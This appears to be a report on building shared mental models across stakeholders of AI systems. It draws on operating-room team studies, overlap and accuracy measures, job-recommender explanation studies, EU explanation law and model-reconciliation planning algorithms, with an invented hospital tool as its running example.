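Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, compared mental models across professions, though they studied the division of work in surgery, not AI. They recruited 20 operating-room teams in Auckland, each with two surgeons, two nurses, an anaesthetist and an anaesthetic technician. Before each of two simulated emergency operations, the team members separately put 20 tasks in order and chose which subteam (surgery, anaesthesia or nursing) was primarily responsible for making sure that each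 one happened. This took 11 to 13 minutes on average.

For the order of a task, the researchers scored each pair of people like this:

similarity = 1 − |rank given by one person − rank given by the other| / 19

The 19 is the largest possible difference between two positions in a list of 20. For responsibility, a pair scored 1 if they named the same subteam and 0 if they didn't. The team's score was the average over all its pairs.

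Agreement averaged 87 percent on order and 70 percent on responsibility. (A summary row in the paper gives 77 and 83 percent on order for the two operations, but the scores for individual tasks average 87.) The order and responsibility averages aren't directly comparable, because two people who shuffled the cards at random would average 65 percent agreement on order, while two people who picked subteams at random would agree a third of the time. After a rough correction for chance, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect agreement, order scores about 63 and responsibility about 55.

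The average for responsibility also combines tasks with very different levels of agreement. Everyone agreed that surgeons make the incision, but for half the tasks agreement averaged only 51 percent. The lowest score, 38 to 39 percent, was for checking that the patient is in the best position on the table. Ninety percent of surgeons said that this was primarily the surgeons' job, while 58 percent of nurses and 53 percent of anaesthesia staff assigned it to their own subteams. A six-person team split evenly between two answers would score 40 percent, because 6 of its 15 pairs would agree. In the operation for a stab wound, the anaesthesia staff and the nurses each claimed ten tasks on average and the surgeons claimed nine, which makes 29 claims to 20 tasks.

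Some of this disagreement may not be real, because participants had to choose one subteam for each task even if they thought two should share it. Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues didn't examine whose answers were correct or whether teams that agreed more performed better. They showed that people who work together in the same room can have different ideas about who does what, so it is risky to assume that people who rarely meet agree.

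### Calculating overlap and accuracy

*Contextualizing the tone of the operating room in practice* cites an analysis of shared mental models in healthcare that lists similarity and accuracy as separate attributes. They need separate formulas too. The simplest approach is to treat each person's mental model as a set of beliefs. The overlap of two sets, *A* and *B*, is the number of beliefs they share divided by the number of different beliefs they contain altogether:

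overlap(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The result is 0 if the two people share nothing and 1 if their beliefs are identical. The joint overlap of three people works the same way, but counts only what all three believe:

joint overlap(*A*, *B*, *C*) = |*A* ∩ *B* ∩ *C*| / |*A* ∪ *B* ∪ *C*|

Both are necessary for cases like the invented hospital, where any two of the developer, doctor and patient share a fact that the third doesn't know:

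- *a*: the blood pressure on file is two years old
- *b*: which measurements go into the score
- *c*: the hospital recommends medication from 15 percent

If the developer believes {*a*, *b*}, the doctor {*b*, *c*} and the patient {*a*, *c*}, every pairwise overlap is 1/3, but the joint overlap is 0. Reporting only the average of the pairs would hide the fact that the three roles have no belief in common.

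Neither formula involves the truth. For that, the researcher needs a reference, a set *R* of correct statements about the system, and two further measures for each person's mental model *M*:

correctness = |*M* ∩ *R*| / |*M*|

completeness = |*M* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

Correctness is the share of a person's beliefs that are true, and completeness is the share of the reference that the person knows. The two are easy to mix up. Hoffman and colleagues suggest calculating the percentage of concepts and propositions in a user's explanation that also appear in an expert's, and say this could indicate completeness. Read literally, their calculation gives correctness, because it is a percentage of the user's explanation rather than the expert's.

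Now suppose that the doctor and the patient both adopt *f*, the false belief that the score uses this morning's reading. The doctor has {*b*, *c*, *f*} and the patient {*a*, *c*, *f*}. With {*a*, *b*, *c*} as the reference, the results are:

| Measure | Before | After both adopt *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of doctor and patient | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Overlap of developer and doctor | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Overlap of developer and patient | 1/3 | 1/4 |
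| Average of the three pairs | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Joint overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness (doctor and patient, each) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Completeness (doctor and patient, each) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The doctor and the patient agree more but understand the tool less well. The average overlap, the joint overlap and completeness don't change, so a team that tracked only those three would miss the problem.

All these fractions depend on how the researcher divides up beliefs. If *b* is split into three beliefs (that age, blood pressure and cholesterol each go into the score), the original overlap between developer and doctor rises from 1/3 to 3/5, although nobody has changed their mind. So the numbers are useful for comparing people who answered the same list, but mean little on their own. It also helps to ask everyone whether each statement is true or false, with "don't know" as an option. Otherwise, a belief someone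 forgot to mention looks like one they don't hold.

Relatedness ratings call for a different measure, the correlation between two people's ratings. If *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are their ratings of pair *i*, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their average ratings, then:

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²]

A value of 1 means the two people's ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Someone who rates every pair two points lower than a colleague still has a correlation of 1 with them. Two people can also have a high correlation but disagree about something important. Suppose the developer and the doctor rate 45 pairs from 1 to 7 and give identical, reasonably varied ratings to 44 of them. For the last pair, this morning's reading and the score, the developer says 1 and the doctor says 7. Their correlation would still be around 0.9, although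 they disagree about the one thing that could lead to the wrong prescription.

### Who decides what is correct

The developer knows the tool best, but if they write the reference, they automatically score full marks and any mistake of theirs counts as a fact. Suppose the developer believes that the tool replaces a missing cholesterol value with the patient's previous one, when it actually uses the average for the patient's age. A doctor who has worked out the actual method from odd scores would get a lower mark for accuracy. If the hospital then wrote its explanations from the reference, everyone might learn the developer's mistake, and overlap, correctness and completeness could all reach 1 even though everyone was wrong.

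It's safer to check each statement against the person or source that can settle it. Running the tool on test cases can show how it handles missing values. The nurse knows when readings go into the record, the patient knows when he last had one taken, and the hospital's policy sets the 15 percent threshold. When several people disagree with the reference on the same point, the team should recheck the reference before correcting them.

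Sometimes no independent reference is available. Kunkel and colleagues couldn't see inside the commercial recommender systems, so they based their cards on published research and earlier interviews and didn't claim to have the ground truth. Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues suggest that for some questions in the operating-room study, such as who should check the patient's position, agreement may matter more than matching the accepted view.

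### A check that each person leaves to the other

Researchers need to take particular care when they ask about responsibility, because two people can seem to agree while neither does the job. The invented developer assumes that doctors check the date of each blood pressure reading, while the doctor assumes that the developer has made the tool reject old ones. Their answers match if a researcher asks whether somebody makes sure that readings are recent (both say yes) or whether it is their own job (both say no). Only asking who does it reveals the disagreement, because the developer names the doctor and the doctor names the developer.

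Merry and colleagues note that two people each believing the other is responsible could be riskier than each believing they are responsible themselves, because in the second case both would act. Most of the disputed tasks in the operating-room study were of the safer kind, claimed by more than one subteam. Even then, Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues point out, people may wrongly assume that they can leave a task to others. Their similarity score can't distinguish the two situations, because a pair gets 0 whether both people claim a task or both disown it. A simple remedy is to list every check with the names of those who say it is theirs. Any check without a name needs an owner before anyone writes an explanation of the tool.

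### How beliefs change during and after elicitation

Asking people about their mental models can change those models. Hoffman and colleagues report that explaining something aloud improves people's understanding of it, and that people who overestimate how well they understand a complex system can discover this by trying to explain it. The doctor might start to describe how this morning's reading reaches the tool, realise that nobody has entered it, and drop the false belief halfway through the interview. The researcher then has to decide which belief to record, and a later improvement may be due to the interview rather than to any explanation the hospital provides.

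The order of the tasks can limit how much the researcher influences participants' answers. Open questions should come first, before the researcher has suggested anything, followed by card tasks and then prediction tests. Participants should find out the right answers only at the end.

People's beliefs about an AI also change as they use it. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* cites a study of a word-guessing game in which people tended to revise their mental models when the AI did something unexpected. This would help the doctor only if the error became visible, but a score based on an old reading looks the same as any other score.

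A software update can make a belief true or false without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the company connects the invented tool to the clinic's blood pressure monitors, so that it does use this morning's reading and belief *f* becomes correct. The overlap between doctor and patient stays at 1/2, but their accuracy improves, and a developer on another team who hasn't heard about the update is now wrong. Reports should therefore give the date and the version of the tool for every result.

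When the system is an AI agent, which carries out tasks on a person's behalf, users also hold beliefs about what it can access and do. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent can't read the files that the version-control software is set to ignore. If that is wrong, sensitive data may go to an outside company. A card sort about how the agent produces code could miss this belief, so the researcher would have to ask specifically what the agent can read, change and send. Sanchez and colleagues leave open the question of how to track mental models as they keep changing. At the hospital, the researcher could start by repeating a few prediction questions in every role after each update. If the tool begins to order blood tests by itself, the researcher should add "the tool" to the possible answers about who checks what.

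## Deciding what every role should be told and what only some need

Once a team knows what people in each role believe about an AI system, it has to decide what to tell them. It can choose between three designs.

With role-specific explanations, the team writes a separate explanation for each role and judges it by how well it serves that role. In the invented hospital, the doctor would get a chart of how much each factor added to the 18 percent, the patient a leaflet about lowering his risk, and the auditor a table of error rates. With a common explanation, everyone gets the same page. A layered explanation starts with a part for everyone, then adds parts for particular roles.

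Even with the layered design, which looks like the obvious compromise, somebody has to decide what goes in the common part. A common part that holds too much makes the patient read the auditor's statistics, but one that leaves out too much may not tell the doctor or the patient how old the blood pressure reading is.

### Sorting the facts

It's easier to decide this one fact at a time. The team lists the facts that came up when it worked out what each role needs and believes. For each fact, it asks who would act differently after learning it, and whose work would suffer if somebody else didn't know it. The answer determines where the fact goes:

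- If everyone involved in the decision needs it to coordinate, it goes in the common part.
- If two roles need it because one hands work or a decision to the other, both get it in the same words.
- If one role needs it for its own work, it goes in that role's part.
- If people only need to know whom to ask, they get a contact instead of the fact.

For the hospital tool, the result might look like this:

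| Fact | Who needs it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The tool uses the latest blood pressure on file, however old | Everyone involved | Common part |
| About 18 in a hundred past patients with similar records had a heart attack or stroke within five years | Everyone involved | Common part |
| The doctor recommends treatment and the patient decides | Everyone involved | Common part |
| A new reading counts only after the nurse enters it and someone runs the tool again | Nurse and doctor | Handover note |
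| How much the tablets are likely to lower this patient's risk | Doctor and patient | Handover note |
| Detailed error rates by age and sex | Auditor | Auditor's part |
| How the tool fills in a missing cholesterol value | Developer | Developer's part, with a contact for everyone else |

The top row describes the tool, so the hospital can share it with anyone. The fact that this man's reading is two years old is also essential, but it is about a patient. The people treating him need it, and the auditor can have it without his name. The past patients whose records went into the training data have no need to see it. A common part may therefore need a general version that the hospital publishes and a restricted version for each case.

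When a team relies on transactive memory, people's knowledge of who knows what, an explanation can name a contact instead of stating a fact. This keeps explanations short, but it works only if the contact is correct, the person named can be reached and can answer, and the reader realises there is something to ask. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A note such as "contact the company with questions about input data" won't help a doctor who doesn't suspect that the reading is old. The explanation itself should include facts that correct an assumption people would never think to question.

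The contact also has to suit the person asking. Referring the doctor to the developer may be fine, but the patient probably needs to ask the doctor, who can then ask the developer. The research on human teams doesn't settle how much to tell everyone and how much to let people find out from their contacts.

### What job seekers, recruiters and employers wanted

The argument for tailoring explanations starts by asking to whom a system is interpretable, the question in the title of a paper by Tomsett and colleagues. Under one definition in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), explainability is always for a particular stakeholder, in a specific context and with a chosen goal, and aims to bring that person's mental model closer to how the AI model behaves. It is therefore sensible to check every explanation against every role. But each role may not need a different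 explanation, because two people with different goals may need the same fact.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from recruitment. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, interviewed two job candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives. They found them through personal contacts, in collaboration with the recruitment agency Randstad. The AI system was a job recommender, which estimates how well a candidate and a vacancy suit each other. It calculates one score for the candidate's side and one for the company's side, and then combines them. Everyone saw its explanations in three forms:

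- a graph whose lines connect the candidate to the vacancy through related jobs, people and job types
- a text of a few paragraphs, which ChatGPT wrote by summarising the graph
- a bar chart of the items in the graph that counted most

The candidates preferred the text, but wanted it shorter and simpler. The graph made them doubt the recommendation, because its lines ran through other vacancies that seemed to suit them better, and they couldn't see why the system hadn't recommended those. The bar chart was nearly useless to them because its bars stood for vacancies and people they had never heard of. They would have liked bars for their own skills.

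The recruiters also preferred the text, partly because they could use it on the phone to persuade a candidate or a company. They disagreed about its length. One wanted plenty to talk about, while the other thought "three paragraphs of three sentences would be fine". They saw little daily use for the graph, though it might help them defend a decision to a supervisor.

The company representatives preferred a simplified graph, which they could take in at a glance. One of them had to read the text four times.

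Schellingerhout and colleagues also worked out two ways to combine the three forms. Candidates and recruiters would start with a short text and could switch to a longer one. A bar chart in matching colours would show how much each point in the text counted, and the graph would be optional. Company representatives would start with the simplified graph and see exact values only on request. The text would support the graph, and a bar chart would show which parts of the text deserved attention.

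Both arrangements use the same elements in a different order, and the text and bars both come from the graph. So the interviews support tailoring the form of an explanation more than its facts. Candidates and recruiters partly agreed on which facts they wanted, as both asked for possible deal-breakers, such as travel and minimum requirements, at the top. These would fit well in a part of the explanation shared by all roles.

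Two people per role are too few to separate the effect of the role from that of the person. The company representatives' text was also more abstract than the candidates', so they may have disliked that particular text rather than text in general. Knowledge of AI didn't explain the preferences, since one candidate who knew a lot about AI preferred the text, and both company representatives preferred the graph without having a strong background in AI. Schellingerhout and colleagues think experience with charts matters more. If they are right, a designer would learn more by asking people whether they like reading charts than by asking their job title.

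### Whether the explanations helped people choose

Preferences don't show whether explanations improve decisions, so Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024), in *Creating Healthy Friction*, gave ten candidates, ten company representatives and ten recruiters realistic tasks for their roles. Candidates chose one of five recommended vacancies on behalf of an imaginary job seeker. Company representatives chose a candidate for a vacancy, and recruiters looked for the best match between a vacancy and several candidates. Everyone could see the text, bar chart and graph and switch each one on or off.

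Participants did the task twice with the same five options, in random order. The explanations showed the weight the AI model actually gave each connection in one round, and weights the researchers had randomised in the other. The researchers timed the decisions and scored each choice from 0 to 3, using a recruitment site's records of how far each pairing of candidate and vacancy had progressed.

| Group | Correctness with random explanations | Correctness with real explanations | Seconds with random explanations | Seconds with real explanations |
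|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1.10 | 0.90 | 262.0 | 229.6 |
| Company representatives | 1.10 | 0.80 | 538.5 | 479.5 |
| Recruiters | 1.80 | 1.40 | 298.8 | 282.3 |
| All | 1.33 | 1.03 | 366.4 | 330.5 |

In every group, people chose slightly faster but slightly less accurately with the real explanations. Participants also rated the real explanations slightly higher for transparency, usefulness and trust. None of these differences was statistically significant.

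The experiment was poorly suited to detecting a benefit. Because the options stayed the same, only 7 of the 30 people changed their choice in the second round, and the second round usually went faster whichever explanations it contained. The random explanations also listed the same facts as the real ones. In the text, the two might differ only in saying "somewhat important" instead of "very important", which many people didn't notice. The statistical test treated the two rounds as if different people had done them, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Schellingerhout and colleagues also looked at the first round alone, which removes the effect of practice, and again found no significant difference in speed, but that comparison had only ten people per role, divided between the two conditions.

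Participants picked out facts from the explanations, such as a candidate's previous jobs, and weighed them using their own judgement. Many named work experience as the system's main argument even when the random explanation gave it less weight than average. Schellingerhout and colleagues conclude that explanations should set out the strengths and weaknesses of each option instead of persuading people. They see value in "healthy friction", where an explanation conflicts with people's views and makes them think again. This friction can also mislead people. One participant favoured the wrong candidate because the graph had a thicker line for that person.

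Candidates and recruiters again preferred the text. The company representatives were split over the graph and often needed the text to understand it. Their clear preference in the earlier interviews was weaker in this group of ten. A hospital would be safer letting each person switch between text and chart than giving every doctor a chart on the assumption that doctors like them.

Neither study compared tailored explanations with a common one. The task study compared real weights with random ones, and Schellingerhout and colleagues leave the comparison of stakeholder-specific and generic explanations to future work. Their results support offering a choice of form but don't show that people decide better with an explanation made for their role.

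### When separate explanations disagree

Separate explanations may also contradict each other, and someone who sees only one of them can't notice. Many explanations of AI outputs use feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs to show how much each one contributed. Two common methods are SHAP and LIME. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared attributions from AI models built from decision trees with those from models built from linear formulas. The attributions differed systematically even when the models made identical predictions, for every dataset in the study and for both SHAP and LIME.

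Different explanation methods can also disagree about a single model. *XALIGN* (2026) cites interviews in which practising data scientists said such disagreement was common and had no streamlined way to understand it. The paper treats the disagreement as a useful source of insight into the model, which makes sense for a developer who has time to investigate.

It makes less sense in a short appointment. Suppose the hospital's software produces the doctor's chart with one method and the patient's leaflet with another, and the chart lists age first while the leaflet lists blood pressure first. The doctor and patient can each read their explanation correctly and still not know why the other disagrees. By Merry and colleagues' standard, two accurate explanations of the same AI model can't conflict, but an attribution chart is only a summary, and nobody could reproduce the 18 percent from it. The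 hospital can reduce the risk of conflict by producing every version from one calculation, as the recruitment studies did with their text, bars and graph.

Even if the versions agree, people can't easily discuss something that only one of them has seen. If the doctor and patient both see the same paragraph, the patient can point to the date of the blood pressure reading and say that the nurse took a newer one an hour ago. If the date appears only on the doctor's screen, the patient has no reason to mention the newer reading.

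Some indirect evidence supports including other people's reasons. Schellingerhout and colleagues describe research on online dating, by Kleinerman and colleagues, in which explanations that considered both parties outperformed one-sided ones when the stakes were high. A two-sided explanation tells people why they might like someone and why that person is likely to be interested in them. The study suggests that the patient may benefit from knowing why the doctor cares about the 15 percent threshold, though it doesn't show that both parties need the same text.

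### One record with several answers

*Explanation for Whom?* (2026) rejects the choice between a single better explanation and a separate one for each audience. It begins with a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same feature-attribution plot and still disagree about whether it has explained anything. Researchers usually judge such plots by properties like stability and faithfulness to the AI model. These properties concern how the plot relates to the model and reveal little about whether it answers the reader's question.

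Philosophers met the same problem in the deductive-nomological account of explanation, in which explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. A deduction can be correct and still answer a different why-question from the one someone asked.

The proposal, called "hospitable" interpretability, is to keep one record of the decision, with a labeled answer, based on that decision, to each of several legitimate questions about it. Where the answers differ, the record shows the difference instead of combining them into one verdict.

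For the 18 percent, such a record could include the following (all invented):

- *Did the tool calculate the score correctly?* Yes, from the data on file.
- *Does the score describe the patient as he is today?* Possibly not, because the blood pressure reading is two years old.
- *Does an 18 mean the same for women as for men?* The company hasn't tested this in the current version.

The developer and the doctor could honestly describe this score differently, one as correct and the other as out of date. A single label such as "reliable" would hide this difference. An ordinary layered explanation might show the doctor only their own part, but here the doctor also learns that the auditor's question has no answer yet.

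The two designs can be combined if the common part contains the main questions with brief answers and the further parts contain the details. Somebody still has to sort the facts, because they have to decide which questions are legitimate for each role. A past patient can reasonably ask whether the company used their record, but not what the tool predicted for the man of 58. The combined record could also become long, and a patient might take several different answers to mean that nobody knows what they are doing. The hospital would have to test this with patients.

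### When the people involved aren't a team

The theory of shared mental models explains how people coordinate by anticipating each other, but a lender and an applicant it has rejected have no joint task. Nor do they want the same outcome, as the doctor and the patient mostly do. Sharing a belief can also do harm, so a regulator shouldn't think too much like the company it inspects. If the hospital's auditor adopts the developer's assumption that doctors check the date of each reading, the auditor may stop looking for cases where they didn't, which the audit should find.

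This is a serious objection to applying the evidence from human teams, which comes from people who worked together. But people with opposed interests still need some facts in common to argue about the same decision. Suppose a lender refuses a loan after its system uses an income figure from the applicant's previous job. The applicant can correct the mistake only after learning which figure the system used, and the lender has to recognise it as the figure behind the refusal. Similarly, opposing lawyers work from the same evidence without sharing their strategies.

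Legal writers also connect explanation with the ability to object. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) argues that information must be understandable to be "meaningful" under European data protection law, so that it gives people grounds to challenge an outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adopts a stricter test from Edwards and Veale (2017): even an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) finds methods for generating explanations inadequate, using credit scoring as its example, and calls for "justifiable AI". A chart might show that an applicant's postcode lowered the score, but not whether the lender was entitled to use the postcode.

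The reply succeeds, but it justifies common content for a different reason. Opponents need to agree on what the decision was, which data and version of the system produced it, what part the AI played and who can change the outcome, but they don't need to be able to predict each other. Such an explanation should be judged by whether people can use it to find and correct mistakes, rather than by whether they work together better.

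When the team sorts the facts, it should also ask whether anyone would need a given fact to challenge the decision. If so, everyone in the dispute should get it. The lender shouldn't have the final say on which facts everyone gets, because it has an interest in choosing ones that make its refusal look justified. A regulator or another outsider with fuller access could check what the lender has left out.

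### What to keep separate

Privacy is the clearest reason to withhold information. The job recommender's explanations sometimes mentioned another candidate who had similar skills and had once filled the vacancy. This confused participants in the task study and lowered their trust, and some suggested referring to "similar candidates" in general. That wording would also protect the other candidate's privacy. The hospital can likewise describe "past patients with similar records" without showing anyone's file.

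A lender's worry about gaming justifies more or less secrecy depending on what people would do with the information. A patient who lowers his blood pressure to improve his score has also lowered his risk, so the hospital should want him to know. But an applicant who borrows money for a day to make an account look healthier hasn't become a better borrower, so the lender has some reason to keep exact thresholds secret. It has much less reason to hide which of the applicant's own data it used.

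A company's claim that an explanation would reveal trade secrets needs outside review. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check that a company can't refuse to explain simply by citing trade secrets. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

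In all these cases, designers can note in the explanation that something is left out and who is allowed to see it. Whatever remains must still be true. If the patient later reads the auditor's part, he may learn more about the tool, but he shouldn't find that the common part was misleading.

### What EU law requires

EU law also entitles different people to different information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Where it allows such decisions, it also gives people the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the outcome. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, one of the introductory notes that help to interpret the law.

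These rights have a large gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the GDPR's provision on automated decisions covers only those based solely on automated processing. It doesn't apply if a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, unless the employee simply follows the recommendation without reviewing it. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

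The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. Article 13 covers what providers must tell deployers so that deployers can understand and use the system. Article 86 gives an affected person the right to have the deployer explain the AI's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", even when a human made the decision. This right applies only if the system is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

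A single document, the explanation card, might help with both articles. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards that present explanations of individual outputs accessibly and state the limits of those explanations.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules, including Article 13, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new dates and notes that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

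| Who must provide it | Who receives it | What it is | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation using personal data (GDPR) | Person the data concern | Meaningful information about the logic and consequences of certain automated decisions | Since 2018 |
| Provider and deployer (AI Act, Article 4) | Their own staff and others who operate the system for them | Support in learning about AI | Since February 2025, in a milder form since July 2026 |
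| Provider (Article 13) | Deployer | Information for understanding and using a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III; from 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Deployer (Article 86) | Affected person | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Market surveillance authority (Article 77) | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documents they need for their work | Since 2 August 2026 |

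Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026 because it isn't in the postponed part of the Act. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk won't apply to Annex III until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. On this reading, few people, if any, can rely on Article 86 in December 2026, but a court could take a different view.

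In the invented hospital, the result can be uneven. Medical devices come under the rules for regulated products, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) confirms that they still have to comply by 2 August 2028. If the tool is a high-risk medical device, the company will have to inform the hospital from then on. But Article 86 won't help the patient unless the tool is also on the Annex III list. The GDPR's provision on automated decisions probably won't either, as long as the doctor doesn't just follow the score. National rules on medical consent may give the patient more. If the hospital did only what these two EU laws require, it might never show its explanation to the patient, who is the only person who knows that the blood pressure reading is two years old.

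## Computing one explanation that fits several mental models

For some AI systems, a program can choose which facts belong in a common explanation, a judgment people have so far had to make themselves. The program takes a written description of what each person believes and searches for the smallest set of corrections to those beliefs needed for one decision to make sense to everyone.

The method comes from automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The program's model of the task includes the starting conditions, the goal, and what each action requires, what it changes and how much time or other resources it uses. A person watching the program has a mental model of the same task. If the two models differ, the program's best plan can look wasteful or even impossible to that person.

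### Correcting one person's model

Earlier programs explained a plan using only their own model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a soliloquy in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). A developer who already knows the program's model may follow such an explanation, but most other people won't. The paper proposes model reconciliation instead, which explains a plan by correcting the person's model.

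Let *S* be the system's model, *H* the person's model and π the plan. *C*(π, *S*) is what the plan costs in *S*, and *C*\*(*S*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in *S*. A plan that doesn't work in a model has infinite cost there. The system has chosen the best plan in its own model:

*C*(π, *S*) = *C*\*(*S*)

An explanation *E* is a set of corrections, all true according to *S*, after which the same plan is also the best in the person's model:

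*C*(π, *H* + *E*) = *C*\*(*H* + *E*)

Model reconciliation looks for the smallest such *E*.

The standard example is Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. To take a block somewhere else, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. An onlooker who expects it to pick up the block, move and put it down will think the tucking is a waste of time. This person doesn't know three things:

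- moving requires a tucked arm
- moving requires a lowered torso
- tucking in the arm also lowers the torso

The smallest explanation is the single correction that moving requires a tucked arm, because an onlooker who knows this can no longer think of a shorter plan.

It can also stop working when the onlooker learns more. If they later hear that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) therefore also defines monotonic explanations, which stay valid whatever else the person learns about the system's model. For Fetch, a monotonic explanation needs two corrections, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. The paper compares this to how doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues but must avoid contradicting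 themselves later in the treatment.

To find the smallest explanation, the program starts from the person's model and tries small sets of corrections before larger ones. It must find the optimal plan again after each attempt, which is slow. On four problems about stacking blocks, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

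### Why separate explanations can clash

When there are several people, running this search once for each of them can go wrong. Suppose that a technician, invented for this report, joins the onlooker. The technician knows that tucking lowers the torso but doesn't know that moving requires anything.

The program tells the onlooker that moving requires a tucked arm, and the technician that moving requires a lowered torso. Both statements are true, and no shorter explanation would work for the person who hears it. Then the technician tells the onlooker that the robot must lower its torso before moving. The onlooker doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, and now thinks the plan will fail. Giving both people both corrections would have the same effect, so combining separate explanations doesn't always produce one that works for everyone. In this case, telling both people only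 that moving requires a tucked arm would work.

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, warn that such inconsistencies could confuse teammates and make them lose trust in the robot. They look for a conformant explanation, a single set of corrections that makes the plan the best one in every model under consideration. They designed it for one person whose beliefs the robot doesn't know exactly, but point out that explaining a plan to several people with different beliefs is the same computing problem.

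### Merging the models

The program first merges everyone's models into one. If each model *H*₁, …, *H*ₙ is a list of conditions, then:

certain = *H*₁ ∩ … ∩ *H*ₙ

possible = (*H*₁ ∪ … ∪ *H*ₙ) \ certain

A condition is certain if it appears in every model, and possible if it appears in some but not all. With *k* possible conditions there are 2ᵏ ways to combine them, so ten already give 1,024 models. To avoid checking them all, the program builds only two:

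- In the most permissive model, the goal is as easy to reach as it can be. Every possible starting fact is true and every possible helpful effect happens, but no possible requirement, harmful effect or extra goal applies.
- In the least permissive model, all of this is reversed, so the goal is as hard to reach as it can be.

The program then searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes its plan optimal in the most permissive model and at least workable in the least permissive one.

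Those two tests are enough to check the robot's plan against everyone's model. Any plan that works in someone's model also works in the most permissive model, because that model's requirements are never stricter. So if the robot's plan has the lowest cost there, no one's model allows a lower-cost plan. A plan that works in the least permissive model also works in everyone's. The argument requires people to agree on the cost of each action, since the method does not address disagreements about cost.

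However, the tests can require more explanation than the people need. For example, suppose the north and south halves of a shortcut are both blocked, but one person wrongly believes that the north half is open and another wrongly believes that the south half is. Both know that the shortcut is unusable, so neither needs to hear why the robot takes the longer route. But in the most permissive model both halves are open, so the program adds a correction that one of them is blocked. The correction could still be useful, because if the two people talked and believed each other, both would expect the robot to take the shortcut.

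### A commander and a teammate

The worked example with two people is a search-and-rescue mission in a damaged building. A robot at point P1 has to collect data at P5, but first needs tools from a human teammate who is inside the building at P10. A commander supervises from outside. Their maps differ:

| Path | Robot's map | Commander's belief | Teammate's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 to P9 | Blocked | Clear | Clear |
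| P2 to P3 | Clear | Blocked | Blocked |
| P4 to P5 | Clear | Clear | Blocked |

The robot plans to meet the teammate at P4, on its way to P5. The commander expects the robot to go through P9 to fetch the tools from P10, and then through P4 to P5. The teammate expects to hand over the tools at P9, and then expects the robot to take a longer route to P5 through P6, P7 and P8.

In the merged model, the only possible condition is the state of the path from P4 to P5, because the commander and the teammate agree about everything else (including their two shared mistakes). The most permissive model lists this path as both clear and collapsed. This contradiction, which nobody believes, is harmless because the program uses the model only for its tests. In the least permissive model the path isn't clear, so the robot's plan fails there until a correction marks the path as clear.

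The program finds an explanation with three corrections: the paths from P4 to P5 and from P2 to P3 are clear, and the path from P1 to P9 is not. The corrections about P1 to P9 and P2 to P3 help both people understand why the meeting should be at P4. The one about P4 to P5 helps only the teammate, but the commander has to read it too, even though she already knows it.

### What a common explanation costs

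Sreedharan and colleagues measured how long the joint search takes, compared with computing a separate explanation for every possible model:

| Possible models | Seconds for separate explanations | Seconds for one conformant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.95 | 11.11 |
| 4 | 41.71 | 37.01 |
| 8 | 195.81 | 117.26 |
| 16 | 936.30 | 291.88 |

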